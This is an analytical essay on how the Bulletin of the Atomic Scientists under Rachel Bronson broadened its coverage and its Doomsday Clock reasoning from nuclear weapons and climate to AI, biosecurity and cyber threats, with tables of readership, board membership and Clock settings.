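# Rachel Bronson and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' turn to disruptive technologies

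## What the Bulletin was before 2015, and why Bronson wanted it to cover more

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is a nonprofit publisher, based at the University of Chicago, that covers technologies that could do harm on the scale of a civilization. Its founders were Chicago scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb. According to the current editor-in-chief, John Mecklin (2020), their first edition was a six-page pamphlet dated December 10, 1945, four months after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The pamphlet became a magazine in 1947. For its cover, Martyl Langsdorf, a painter married to one of the founders, drew a clock face with the minute hand at seven minutes to midnight.

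That drawing became the Doomsday Clock, the Bulletin's symbol of how close humanity is to a catastrophe of its own making. Eugene Rabinowitch, a biophysicist who cofounded the Bulletin and edited it for decades, set the hand himself until he died in 1973. The Science and Security Board, a panel of outside experts, now decides the time each year after consulting a Board of Sponsors made up of eminent scientists and public figures.

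Rachel Bronson led the Bulletin from February 2015 to January 2025. She is a political scientist who specializes in the Middle East. She wrote her Columbia doctorate on Syrian foreign policy and published a book on the United States and Saudi Arabia in 2006. She directed Middle East studies at the Council on Foreign Relations and then spent eight years at the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, while also teaching a course on global energy, according to her official biography, the Bulletin's *Rachel Bronson*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) announced her appointment as executive director and publisher on February 2, 2015. In the announcement, Robert Rosner, co-chair of the Science and Security Board, recommended her for her knowledge of energy and climate, and nobody mentioned artificial intelligence. She was still executive director in January 2017 and was president and CEO a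 year later. She is now a senior advisor to the Bulletin and a nonresident fellow at the Chicago Council.

### The widening that Bronson inherited

Climate change was the first subject added alongside nuclear weapons, and the magazine had printed articles on it long before it affected the Clock. In a 2023 article for the Kroc Institute, a peace studies center at the University of Notre Dame, Bronson traced contributors' warnings about human changes to the atmosphere back to the early 1960s. In 1978 the magazine ran a cover story on whether mankind was warming the Earth, and the answer was an unqualified yes.

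Climate change became a factor in setting the Clock in January 2007, when the Bulletin's directors moved the hand from seven minutes to midnight to five and gave climate change as one of two reasons. *Doomsday draws two minutes closer* (Brumfiel, 2007) reported this as a first for the group. In their statement explaining the new setting, the directors ranked global warming "second only to nuclear weapons" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *5 minutes to midnight*, 2007). Some accounts also date the start of the Bulletin's official work on climate to 2007, but one dates it to 2009.

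The later date, 2009, comes from Matthew De George's December 2021 profile of Bronson in the *Pennsylvania Gazette*, the University of Pennsylvania's alumni magazine. He wrote that climate became a "core topic" that year, but he didn't name a decision or a document. The Clock's hand did not move between January 2007 and January 2010, so 2009 cannot be the date of a change to the Clock. At most, it is the year the editors made climate one of their main subjects.

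All this happened under Bronson's predecessor, Kennette Benedict, who retired in 2015 after nine years as executive director. During her tenure, a vote also divided the old Board of Directors into an expert panel that sets the Clock and a Governing Board of trustees who look after strategy and money. The Bulletin's *Science and Security Board* dates that vote to 2008.

Bronson later called including climate change in the Clock one of the most controversial decisions the organization had made. Critics found it odd to combine nuclear war, which could wipe out civilization in minutes, with warming, which works over decades. In the Kroc Institute article, she defended the decision by arguing that the Clock is meant to show only whether humanity is at greater risk today than at earlier moments. In 1947 only one technology could destroy life on Earth, so nobody had to decide whether the Clock measured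 nuclear danger or danger from human technology in general. The directors chose the general reading in 2007, which allowed them to add biology and computing later without another change of principle.

In their 2007 statement, the directors did not yet list biotechnology, cyberattack or AI as threats. They mentioned biological weapons only as something that American planners hoped nuclear weapons would deter. In a press release from the same day, preserved in ScienceBlog's *Doomsday clock moves forward 2 minutes*, the astronomer Martin Rees went slightly further by raising emerging technologies in the life sciences.

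By January 2010 the Bulletin's standard description of the Clock included the life sciences. One version appears in the New York Academy of Sciences' *Averting the Risk of Nuclear Annihilation for Now*. Another, quoted by the blog Boiling Spot (2010), has the Clock monitoring "new developments in the life sciences that could inflict irrevocable harm". News reports of the Clock's settings gave narrower reasons. The board moved the hand back to six minutes that month over the "twin threats" of nuclear weapons and climate change, according to Physics Today's *Doomsday Clock now at 6 minutes to midnight* (2010). Two years later the hand returned to five minutes, and the wire report *'Doomsday' ticks closer on nuclear, climate fears* (2012) gave the same two reasons. Hanes, in a history of the Clock for History.com, wrote that by 2012 it had expanded to take in emerging technologies, which fits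 the Bulletin's description of the Clock but not the reasons reporters heard for moving it.

In January 2014, a year before Bronson's appointment, the board gave the new technologies their own section in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Five Minutes Is Too Close* (2014), a letter to the United Nations Secretary-General and the members of the Security Council. The board asked what happens when scientists build something with good intentions and society cannot control it. Bioengineering might eradicate diseases or arm terrorists with infectious weapons, and robots might help after a disaster or hunt and kill people. The board attributed these possibilities to advances in computing, noting that the fastest computer had gone from just over one petaflop (a quadrillion calculations a second) in 2010 to 33.86 petaflops in 2013. It asked for new rules and institutions to manage emerging technology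 and named military robotics and cyber warfare as challenges to the laws of war, but it did not yet use the term "artificial intelligence".

The board used it a year later. Eden, Rosner and colleagues (2015), in *Three Minutes and Counting*, began their passage on new technology with the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, where medical scientists knew what to do but political institutions reacted badly. They argued that synthetic biology would demand faster reactions, and warned that cyberattacks could destabilize governments and financial institutions. Their only sentence on AI reported that "a number of prominent individuals" had expressed concern about human command and control. The board itself worried that science was outpacing society's ability to govern it, and recommended institutions with the specific job of looking into catastrophic misuse.

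The board moved the Doomsday Clock from five minutes to midnight to three because of climate inaction and the modernization of nuclear arsenals, not because of Ebola or AI, which its statement also mentioned. Bronson had no part in the statement. The fifteen members of the board signed it, and the Bulletin announced her appointment some days later.

According to De George, the expansion "predated her arrival" and Bronson "doubled down" on it. If anything, "predated" is too weak, because before Bronson joined the Bulletin, its expert board had already named biotechnology, cyberattack and AI as concerns and asked governments for new institutions to deal with them.

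### From "emerging" to "disruptive"

The change under Bronson is clearest in the Bulletin's mission statement. A version from about 2015, which includes the phrase "For 70 years", appears in the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. It lists nuclear weapons and disarmament, the changing energy landscape, climate change, and "emerging technologies". It is unclear whether Benedict's staff or Bronson's wrote it. The Bulletin was describing itself inconsistently at the time. The announcement of Bronson's appointment ended with the old wording about the life sciences, although the board had moved on to cyber weapons and robots a year before. By January 2016, a description reprinted in TRANSCEND Media Service's *It Is Still 3 Minutes to Midnight* (2016) included both "emerging biotechnologies" and "cybertechnology".

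The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Annual Report 2017* shortens the list to three topics: nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies. Energy, the field for which Rosner had recommended Bronson, no longer appears separately. The wording of the new label did not become consistent right away. Mecklin wrote of "emerging disruptive technologies" in the same report, and Bronson used "emerging technologies" in her letter for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018).

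The Bulletin went further in its next revision, in the *Annual Report 2018*, where it committed to helping reduce "manmade existential threats such as nuclear war, climate change, and disruptive technologies". The Bulletin uses "existential threat" to mean one that could end civilization, and perhaps the human species. Disruptive technologies, which had been a topic of coverage a year earlier, were now listed alongside nuclear war as an existential threat.

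The same annual report includes the Clock statement of January 2019, in which the Science and Security Board counted two existential threats, nuclear weapons and climate change, and treated information warfare as something that made both worse. The mission statement, which is partly a text for donors, therefore claimed more for the new technologies than did the board, whose job was to judge them.

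The most recent wording, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Annual Report*, comes from the tenure of Bronson's successor, Alexandra Bell. It defines the Bulletin's field as all human-caused existential threats and, for the first time in this series, names biosecurity and artificial intelligence as examples of disruptive technologies. Elsewhere, the report now treats biological threats as a separate coverage area, bringing the total to four.

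### Her reasons

Bronson made her case piecemeal, in letters, interviews and a magazine profile. She gave the fullest version in an oral history of November 17, 2016, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Rachel Bronson's Interview*. Asked how the Bulletin's role might change, she said that Rabinowitch, one of its founders, had wanted it to deal first with nuclear weapons and then with the "dangerous presents" of Pandora's box. She dated this aim to the late 1940s and early 1950s and offered the magazine's early climate articles as evidence that the founding generation took it seriously.

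The original sentence is a little later than that. Mecklin (2018) quoted more of it, saying that people had expected many more "dangerous presents from Pandora's box of modern science" to follow the atom bomb, and that the public would have to be educated accordingly. It most likely comes from the opening pages of *The Atomic Age*, a 1963 anthology of Bulletin articles that Rabinowitch edited with Morton Grodzins. Mecklin also cited a 1970 article, "Twenty-Five Years Later", in which Rabinowitch called the nuclear problem "but one aspect of a broader and more complex challenge" from science and technology.

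Both texts are recollections, one written about eighteen years after the founding and the other twenty-five. They are good evidence of how a founder came to understand his project, but weaker evidence of what the scientists of 1945 intended. The early aims that Rabinowitch listed in 1970 were nuclear ones, such as warning that other countries would soon have the bomb. Still, the quotation was useful to an organization with "atomic" in its name, because it let the Bulletin present its newest subjects as part of its original purpose. Bronson used it again in her letter for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2020 Doomsday Clock statement* (2020). An undated self-description, which survives as Fairewinds' *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, goes directly from Pandora's box to cyberattacks, genetic engineering and AI.

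Bronson's appeal to the founders rests on an argument that science is dangerous because it moves faster than the institutions that should govern it. She made this argument in 2016 and again in her letter for the Bulletin's *A new abnormal* (2019), where she also asked for new forms of governance. She predicted to De George that science would advance more in the next 40 years than in all of human history. Meanwhile, she said, governments had abandoned the Cold War's arms control arrangements and had built nothing comparable for climate.

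The 40-year figure is rhetoric, and the Science and Security Board had already made the overall argument in much the same terms in 2014 and 2015. Bronson added a reason for a small publisher to take on the job. She told the museum's interviewer that governments live under the "tyranny of the inbox", while people outside them have the luxury of a longer view.

In her letter for the 2018 annual report, Bronson wrote that managing the risks of science in order to enjoy its benefits reminded her of the struggles of the Manhattan Project scientists after they had made the bomb. Her examples were geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), gene editing and AI. AI, she wrote, promised enormous benefits but could cause unemployment on a global scale and remove human agency from the battlefield. It might even "erase humans from the narrative", a phrase she credited to Jaan Tallinn, a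 member of the Board of Sponsors.

This is also an argument about danger, and the comparison is loose. The scientists of 1945 were reacting to a weapon that had already destroyed two cities, while most of what Bronson listed in 2018 was still a possibility. In both cases, experts understand a technology before the public does and have to decide what they owe the public. Two years later, Mecklin made the comparison more strongly, describing the challenge of managing the new technologies as equal to the one the atomic scientists faced after Hiroshima.

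Bronson thought only some parts of AI belonged in the Bulletin. In the 2016 interview she said that driverless cars were interesting but that the magazine probably would not publish on them. She did see a place for coverage of computers that recode themselves and perhaps remove people from the story. Mass unemployment, which she included in 2018, might not have met that standard.

Bronson also argued that broader coverage would reach young readers, a reason separate from how dangerous the technologies were. She said in 2016 that half of the Bulletin's audience was 35 or younger. These readers had never practiced hiding under a school desk from a nuclear attack. She expected the next generation to come to nuclear issues "by bending backwards from pandemics or artificial intelligence", starting with a newer worry and discovering that others were as large. An organization that covered only nuclear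 issues would miss them. She had seen a similar shift at the Future of Life Institute, a newer nonprofit that had begun with AI and was "backing into nuclear risk" while the Bulletin was moving the other way.

She offered this as a forecast, and there has been little evidence for it since. In January 2020 she reported a resurgence of interest in all three of the Bulletin's subjects, especially among people 35 and under. By the Bulletin's count, its audience grew by 500% during her tenure. But in the 2025 report, about 46% of website visitors were under 35, close to the half she had cited nine years before. The number of young readers grew, but so did the number of older ones, and there is no evidence in the figures that AI or pandemics brought them. Bronson herself attributed the growth in 2016 to fear of a new nuclear age and a president-elect who talked loosely about nuclear weapons.

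Finally, Bronson told De George in 2021 that she was dismayed by the way debates over new technology forced people to be either unquestioning adopters or implacable Luddites. She said the Bulletin could be somewhere "you can come and see the shape of the debate". Her argument was mainly that other outlets weren't giving readers this, though she also held that honesty about the risks was the way to get the most out of the benefits. The role suited her too, since she said of many of the Bulletin's subjects, "I am not the expert, but I know an expert when I see them."

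### Where she ranked AI

Bronson could have all these reasons without believing that AI was as dangerous as nuclear war, and she did not say it was. In November 2016 she told the museum's interviewer that nuclear weapons and climate change were the existential threats and that the emerging technologies "don't yet rise" to their level. She said her organization thought those two should count in the Clock, "with a nod towards emerging technologies". *It is still three minutes to midnight*, the Bulletin's Clock statement from January 2016, also has those two at the top. In the 2017 annual report Bronson wrote of "unnamed ethical challenges that we may face" from disruptive technologies, much more tentative wording than she used for nuclear proliferation.

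The order was the same seven years later, when chatbots were in general use. In her December 2023 article for the Kroc Institute, Bronson defined the Clock by nuclear weapons and unmitigated climate change alone, though the article was about climate. On February 6, 2024, she spoke at the University of Chicago's International House with Daniel Holz, an astrophysicist and co-chair of the Science and Security Board. The student newspaper, the Chicago Maroon, did not give the year, but Bronson discussed the 2024 Clock statement as that year's. She described a "bucket of disruptive technologies" that the Bulletin watched for two reasons: they were threat multipliers, making other dangers worse, and they showed what was on the horizon. She said AI had "the potential to be really dangerous", but the board "is not yet convinced that it is an existential threat".

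Holz agreed that AI was not yet an existential threat, because its true threat level was too uncertain. But he did call disinformation, which AI could make worse, "existential." He meant that social media made it very hard to know what was real, not that it would kill everyone directly. In that indirect sense, the mission statement could include a disruptive technology among the existential threats even though the Bulletin's president told an audience that AI was not yet one.

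## What the Bulletin published on AI, biotechnology and cyber

In 2016, Bronson described her test for AI stories to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Under it, the Bulletin would cover computers that rewrite their own code but probably not driverless cars. Her editors followed the test only loosely. Most of the technology articles they promoted over the next decade were about existing weapons, laboratories and false information, and by 2024 they were running stories on AI that reads medical test results.

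### Who chose the stories

John Mecklin, the editor-in-chief, ran the editorial side and judged the article more than its subject. In the Bulletin's 2017 annual report he described his test as "almost an equation," in which importance times interest value equals how good the story is. A story that interests nobody therefore scores zero, however important its subject. Outside experts wrote much of the copy, often for free. In the year to June 2024 the Bulletin valued this donated writing at $642,834, more than twice what the magazine earned.

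Bronson worked on strategy, staff and partnerships. In the 2018 annual report of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, she wrote that larger contributions in 2017 and 2018 had allowed it to invest in people and programs, and new editors arrived that year. She also reported closer ties with *Teen Vogue* and the video company NowThis, both meant to reach younger readers. In 2017 a trustee hosted a private dinner at which Eric Horvitz, the head of Microsoft's research labs and a member of the Board of Sponsors, discussed his work on human and machine learning. The annual reports don't credit Bronson with any of the individual AI articles. She influenced them indirectly, through the subjects she made central and the editors she had the money to hire.

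### Military AI, 2017 and 2018

The earliest of the main AI pieces was an interview by Lucien Crowder, then the Bulletin's senior editor, with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Crowder (2017) asked him about "Slaughterbots", a film under eight minutes long in which the head of a fictional company demonstrates a tiny drone that recognizes faces, evades capture and carries an explosive charge that can blow open a skull. The film was Russell's idea, the Future of Life Institute paid for it, and the production team made the drones entirely with computer graphics.

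Russell wanted a film because he thought officials misunderstood the danger. He was worried about the number of weapons, but a senior Defense Department official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the runaway AI of the *Terminator* movies. Tens of thousands of remotely piloted drones would need more pilots than anyone could find. Once software makes the decision to kill, an attacker can launch as many drones as he can buy, and a small weapon becomes a weapon of mass destruction. Russell thought the software would need to be only 50 percent reliable, which probably made the task easier than building a chip for a self-driving car. He guessed that a wartime crash program could produce such weapons in under two years.

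The story was therefore closer to the driverless cars Bronson had set aside than to the self-rewriting computers she wanted covered. It did fit her broader worry about machines that remove human involvement.

Crowder objected that a treaty might restrain armies but not private buyers. Russell replied that anyone using a few dozen drones might as well fly them by hand, so a treaty only had to prevent mass production. He compared it to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, he said, but nobody mass-produces the weapons, partly because chemical companies must check who is placing large orders. Crowder also objected that every weapon in history has met a countermeasure. Russell said he knew of no effective defense against a large swarm, but that he knew nothing about classified work. He thought a ban within ten years was less likely than not, but that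 a partial ban on antipersonnel weapons might be possible.

These were fair questions, but Crowder also told Russell that the film "came out great", and no opponent of a ban took part. Readers got a good explanation of one side's case, but not yet the "shape of the debate" that Bronson later said the Bulletin could offer.

In April 2018, the Bulletin published "Military applications of artificial intelligence" with the Stanley Foundation, an American foundation that works on international security. The package had articles by five experts from around the world. In the best known of them, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that AI is an enabler for a military, like electricity or the combustion engine, and "is not a weapon".

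If Horowitz was right, governments could not ban military AI any more than they could ban military electricity, and would have to judge each use separately. Russell could have accepted most of this. He had told Crowder that he did not object to AI in surveillance, logistics or missile defense, and wanted only to keep machines from making the decision to kill. The remaining dispute was whether a treaty could separate that use from the others. The Bulletin later called Horowitz's article "an essential reference", though in a report written partly for donors.

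The bimonthly magazine's last issue of 2018, "Existential nexus: The intersection of technological risks", was about how dangers combine. Bronson later drew on the same idea when she spoke of threat multipliers.

### Cyber and disinformation

By 2019 much of the technology coverage was about online information, the subject of three of the five sample articles on disruptive technologies in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Annual Report 2019*. The other two were about dangerous pathogens. In the most ambitious of the five, Herb Lin, a cyber policy specialist at Stanford and a member of the Science and Security Board, argued that information warfare is an existential threat in its own right, as well as raising the risk of nuclear war and holding back action on climate. Lin was giving his own view, which went further than the board's statement of January 2020. That statement treated information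 warfare as something that made the two main threats worse.

The other two articles were by Matt Field, who joined as an associate editor in 2018. One traced how a news account on Twitter had spread a conspiracy theorist's false report of a nuclear explosion in the South China Sea. For the other, he asked Randy Picker, a law professor at the University of Chicago, whether breaking up the big technology companies would solve the problems of online hate and election meddling, and Picker said no. Antitrust is far removed from threats to civilization, but a third article by Field, outside this sample, was much closer to the Bulletin's original subject. It examined a proposal by two American experts to use AI in nuclear command and control, the system through which leaders order and carry out a nuclear launch.

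In February 2020 Jake Tibbetts, a master's student at Berkeley, wrote one of the Bulletin's clearest technical pieces, an essay on quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. Tibbetts thought American fears of losing a quantum race to China were overstated, because cryptographers were already developing codes that a quantum computer could not break. The essay won the Bulletin's annual award for new writers, and the Bulletin reprinted it in *75 years and counting* (2021).

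Tibbetts worried that adversaries could store encrypted messages they had already copied and wait for a machine powerful enough to read them. Classified information can keep its intelligence value for up to 30 years, so a secret encrypted in 2019 might still matter in 2049. The National Security Agency had said that new algorithms often take 20 years to deploy fully. With a new standard expected around 2024, some systems might still be using the old codes in 2044. Tibbetts recommended upgrading much faster, starting with the most sensitive systems, and setting up decoy networks full of worthless encrypted files to waste an attacker's time. His argument depends on his dates and on someone eventually building a powerful enough machine, but a government could act on it without first deciding who was ahead in the race to build one.

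### Biosecurity and the Pathogens Project

The Bulletin wrote about laboratory accidents before the coronavirus pandemic. In 2019 Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, investigated an explosion at VECTOR, a Russian research center that houses the smallpox virus. The same year a Bulletin video mocked "gain of function" experiments, in which scientists alter potentially pandemic viruses to make them spread more easily among new species. In early 2020 the Bulletin and *The New Yorker* jointly published "Hot zone in the heartland?", Elisabeth Eaves's long article on the safety of American biodefense laboratories, including one under construction in Kansas.

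The Bulletin already had writers who could cover the pandemic when it began. Field reported that experts agreed the virus was not a bioweapon but disagreed about whether it could have leaked from a research lab. His article drew more than 360,000 page views. Lentzos and another columnist, Laura Kahn of Princeton, also wrote repeatedly about the pandemic, and one of their articles called for a credible investigation into the virus's origin.

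The Pathogens Project took the subject beyond journalism. Its Independent Task Force on Research with Pandemic Risks, which Lentzos co-directed, examined pathogen research that could start a pandemic if something went wrong. On February 28, 2024, the task force went to the United Nations headquarters to present its report, *A Framework for Tomorrow's Pathogen Research*. The Bulletin later used a photograph of the event in its appeal for donations.

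This was a different kind of work for the Bulletin because the task force's members had to agree on a common text, whereas an editor can print Russell one month and Horowitz a few months later without choosing between them. Launching the report at the United Nations suggests that the task force was addressing governments in general rather than one country's regulators. The launch gave the report a prominent platform but did not commit any government to the framework. The task force was also less separate from the Bulletin than "independent" might imply, since Lentzos had been a Bulletin columnist for years.

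The project probably owed more to Bronson's side of the organization than most of the articles did, because it needed outside partners and multiyear grants. In her financial commentary for the Bulletin's *2024 Annual Report*, she wrote that the Bulletin would have to renew that support to maintain the impact of its biological work.

### AI coverage after ChatGPT, and a desk of its own

AI became a large part of the Bulletin's output in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. In the New Year newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Sara Goudarzi wrote that AI had taken up "a generous amount of real estate" on the site. She said authors and editors had tried to explain how the applications worked and what their risks and possibilities were. Field's selection of the year's best biosecurity work also included an article on whether AI could help bioterrorists.

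The Bulletin's tone in 2024 was skeptical. In its review of the year, it described AI's capabilities as "sometimes, overblown" and questioned whether AI was suited to important decisions, such as analyzing health tests and surveillance databases. Other technology stories that year covered the industry's influence on politics and journalism. Bronson's 2016 test, applied strictly, would have excluded several of these subjects. By then so many institutions used AI that the Bulletin was covering it partly as a question of who holds power.

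The staff changed along with the coverage. The 2018 annual report no longer listed Crowder on the staff. In 2019 Field oversaw all the disruptive technology content. A year later Mecklin described him as leading the biosecurity coverage, and by the end of 2023 Goudarzi was reviewing the year in disruptive technologies while Field reviewed biosecurity. So the single job had become two sometime between early 2021 and the end of 2023. The pandemic is a likely reason, since it had given Field a full-time subject.

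By January 2025, the month Bronson left, the website of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists listed Biosecurity next to Disruptive Technologies in its main menu, with a separate entry for the Pathogens Project. The mission statement changed more slowly. The 2024 version still had three main areas, with "advances in bioresearch and artificial intelligence" under disruptive technologies. The 2025 report named the same two examples a year later.

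The arrangement continued after Bronson left. In January 2026 a newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) listed Goudarzi as disruptive technologies editor and Field as biosecurity editor. Goudarzi's theme for 2025 was how big technology companies had redefined government and the economy. Her examples in the 2025 annual report of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists included the access that Elon Musk's DOGE team gained to government databases holding millions of people's personal information. Field's pages covered changes in American public health policy under Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and the danger of "mirror bacteria", organisms engineered from mirror images of the molecules that life on Earth uses.

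Catastrophic AI risk, the subject closest to Bronson's self-rewriting computers, was prominent in the Bulletin's work by the end of 2025. Its main fundraising evening that November was about AI as an existential risk, and the speakers included Jaan Tallinn and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president. In the December magazine, the governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that independent voices on AI's science, risks and governance were needed more than ever because very powerful companies were driving its development. He thought the Bulletin could be one of those voices.

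### How far the coverage shifted

The magazine's themes changed less than the website did. Of its six issues in 2018, two were about climate, one was about missile defense, one was about verifying arms control agreements, and one collected good news on reducing global risks. Only "Existential nexus" was about technological risks in general. The mix was similar in 2025, the year after Bronson's last full year. The May issue was about pandemics, and the others before December covered nuclear materials, environmental tipping points, geopolitical flashpoints and the Trump administration's effect on global order.

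The December 2025 issue was partly about technology. For the 80th anniversary, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) asked experts about the future of its "four primary coverage areas", two of which were biological threats and other disruptive technologies. Counting it as half an issue brings the 2025 total to one and a half out of six. In 2024, the magazine published a September issue on protecting elections, which overlaps with disinformation, and an article on "the Greta Thunberg of AI". Technology gained far more prominence on the website, where it had two editors and two sections by the time Bronson left.

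Readership is harder to judge. The Bulletin's claim that its audience grew by 500% under Bronson means that it became six times as large. The annual reports give these totals for the website:

| Year | Page views | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 2.8 million (calculated from 2017) | not given |
| 2017 | 4.3 million | up 52% |
| 2018 | 3.6 million | down about 16% |
| 2019 | 4.3 million | up 21% |
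| 2020 | 7.4 million | up 72% |
| 2023 | about 6.5 million (calculated from 2024) | not given |
| 2024 | almost 7 million "views" | up about 8% |

From 2016 to 2024 the total grew by about 150%. To reach 500%, the Bulletin would have had to start from fewer than 1.2 million page views a year and more than double its traffic before the end of 2016. That is possible, because Bronson arrived in February 2015. The claim may also count something else, such as people or social media followers. The Bulletin has been inconsistent about its units, calling the same 2.8 million for 2017 "visits" in one place and "website visitors" in another. Mecklin called 2024 a record year, although its total was below the 7.4 million page views of 2020. Either "views" is a narrower measure or 2024 was not a record year. Growth was large by any of these figures, but the published page views do not support 500%.

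The best evidence that technology coverage drove some of that growth comes from 2020, when Field's article on the origin of the virus drew more page views than any other that Mecklin singled out that year, equal to about a tenth of the year's increase. But the pandemic sent readers looking for such an article, and much of the Bulletin's coronavirus coverage was about public health rather than technology. In other years the biggest successes were on older subjects. An article on an American nuclear warhead fuze drew more than 80,000 readers in 2017, and an essay by young climate strikers drew more than 80,000 page views in 2019. Field's article on AI in nuclear command and Lentzos's on VECTOR drew just over 40,000 between them. The most-read article of 2024, with 385,000 views, was Alex Wellerstein's study of how many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, first published in 2020. In 2025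 it was an article on Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, with about 430,000.

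## How the Science and Security Board brought new technologies into the Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin's editors could publish on any technology, but only the Science and Security Board could let it affect the Doomsday Clock. The board took up new technologies more slowly than the editors did. Its January 2015 statement included only one sentence on AI, and eleven years later its statement named AI in the opening paragraph.

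### How the board reaches a time

The board meets each November. According to De George, Bronson asked it whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than a year ago, and how the present compares with all the earlier years of the Clock. The members then talk for days, in no fixed order. They have to agree first on whether to change the Clock, then on which way and how far to move it. Bronson introduced topics and brought the experts back to the point when discussion stalled, which De George compared to directing traffic. The members also consult the Board of Sponsors. John Mecklin writes up their reasoning as the Clock statement, and the Bulletin announces the time in January.

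The Bulletin publishes no formula for setting the Clock and no weights for the different threats. Robert Latiff, a retired Air Force major general on the board, told De George that before the Clock was moved in 2020, some people asked whether the members really understood what they were doing. They debated it "for a while" and decided that they did.

Bronson's job gave her some influence over what the board discussed, but she did not decide where to set the Clock's hands. A Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists web page from about 2024 listed her alongside the board's members but defined setting the hands as the board's responsibility. In her preface to the 2020 statement, Bronson called Mecklin "the writer of this report", so a striking phrase may be his rather than the experts'.

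### Who joined, and when

Most of the board's known specialists in the new subjects joined under Bronson. Herb Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, and Suzet McKinney, who had overseen emergency preparedness at Chicago's public health department, joined in March 2016, thirteen months after Bronson took over. In the announcement, which the blogger Michele Kearney reposted (Kearney, *The Bulletin welcomes new Board members*, 2016), the board's co-chair, Lynn Eden, noted that the Bulletin's readers already knew Lin's work. Latiff, who had written a book on technology and future war, joined in October 2019 with Asha George, the head of a commission on biodefense (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Welcoming new board members*, 2019).

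The table counts each member once, by main field, using the lists in the 2017 and 2018 annual reports and the web page from about 2024. It leaves out Bronson and the executive chair, Jerry Brown. Some members, such as Steve Fetter, who has worked on both nuclear weapons and climate, were hard to classify; the table counts him under nuclear weapons.

| Main field | 2017 | 2018 | About 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
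| Nuclear weapons and security | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Climate and energy | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Biosecurity and public health | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cyber | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Military technology | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other physics | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 14 | 16 |

Biosecurity expertise on the board grew the most, but nuclear and climate experts still held ten of the sixteen seats at the end. Lin and Latiff could speak about military uses of AI, but AI was no member's main field. In February 2024, Bronson told an audience in Chicago that the board, made up of experts in other subjects, was not yet convinced AI was an existential threat.

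The Board of Sponsors did have AI expertise. Jaan Tallinn, who cofounded Skype and two organizations that study existential risk, joined in June 2016. Lawrence Krauss, the physicist who then chaired the sponsors, welcomed him with a warning about technologies that could "potentially wipe us out as a species" (Kearney, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists announces the appointment of Jaan Tallinn*, 2016). Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and George Church, a Harvard geneticist and pioneer of synthetic biology, followed in March 2017 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Meet our new board members*, 2017). But the sponsors only advise, and Tallinn and Horvitz were two of the 36 sponsors listed in that year's annual report.

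The new experts joined during Bronson's tenure, but the dates alone don't prove that she chose them. The chairs of the boards explained the choices in the announcements, and the Science and Security Board's duties include finding its new members.

### What each statement did with technology

The board set these times between 2015 and 2026:

| January | Time to midnight | Role of the new technologies |
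|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 minutes (was 5) | A concern, but not a cause of the move |
| 2016 | 3 minutes | A possible future threat |
| 2017 | 2.5 minutes | Hacking and deception campaigns were a partial cause |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Online deception was a partial cause |
| 2019 | 2 minutes | Information warfare made nuclear and climate dangers worse |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Information warfare made both dangers worse |
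| 2021 | 100 seconds | Disinformation weakened the response to danger |
| 2022 | 100 seconds | Disinformation weakened the response to danger |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Secondary to Russia's war in Ukraine |
| 2024 | 90 seconds | Generative AI was a new concern of uncertain size |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Misuse of biology and emerging technologies joined the main list of threats |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | AI and biotechnology were among the dangers leaders had failed to reduce |

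In 2016 the board still ranked new technologies well below its two existential threats, nuclear war and climate change. It asked leaders only to pay attention to emerging sciences that "could become a major threat to humanity". TechRadar ran the headline *Scientists behind Doomsday Clock warn of impending Skynet future*, though the article attributed the Clock's time largely to the two existential threats.

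In January 2017, technology became part of the case for moving the Clock. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017), the board cited cyberattacks and deception campaigns that the Russian government had apparently directed against the American election. It reasoned that governments need public confidence to deal with major threats, so whatever weakens that confidence makes the world more dangerous. The board moved the hand 30 seconds closer to midnight, and explained that it had moved it by less than a minute for the first time because Donald Trump had been president for only a few days.

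Bronson's preface to the statement gave a better example of the danger of false news than the election. A Pakistani minister, reacting to a fabricated news story about Israel, had posted a tweet touting Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The harm false news does to democracy is hard to measure, but here a false story led a nuclear-armed government to make a public threat.

The board was much more tentative about other technologies. It wrote that autonomous machines could become an existential threat "in coming decades" without good governance, and it was particularly worried about weapons that decide to kill without human supervision. It also saw a "dark side" to Crispr, a gene-editing tool that might help someone make a bioweapon. It judged the potentially existential threats from emerging technologies to be "limited at the current time" and asked governments to monitor and, where possible, anticipate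 them.

In the 2018 statement, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists included in its 2017 annual report, the board repeated that warning word for word, then said monitoring was no longer enough. It wanted leaders to find better collective ways of managing new technology. The board said that autonomous weapons, the misuse of gene editing, and possible hacking of computer systems with access to more than 20 billion personal devices "already pose potential global security risks", although it had previously placed the danger decades away.

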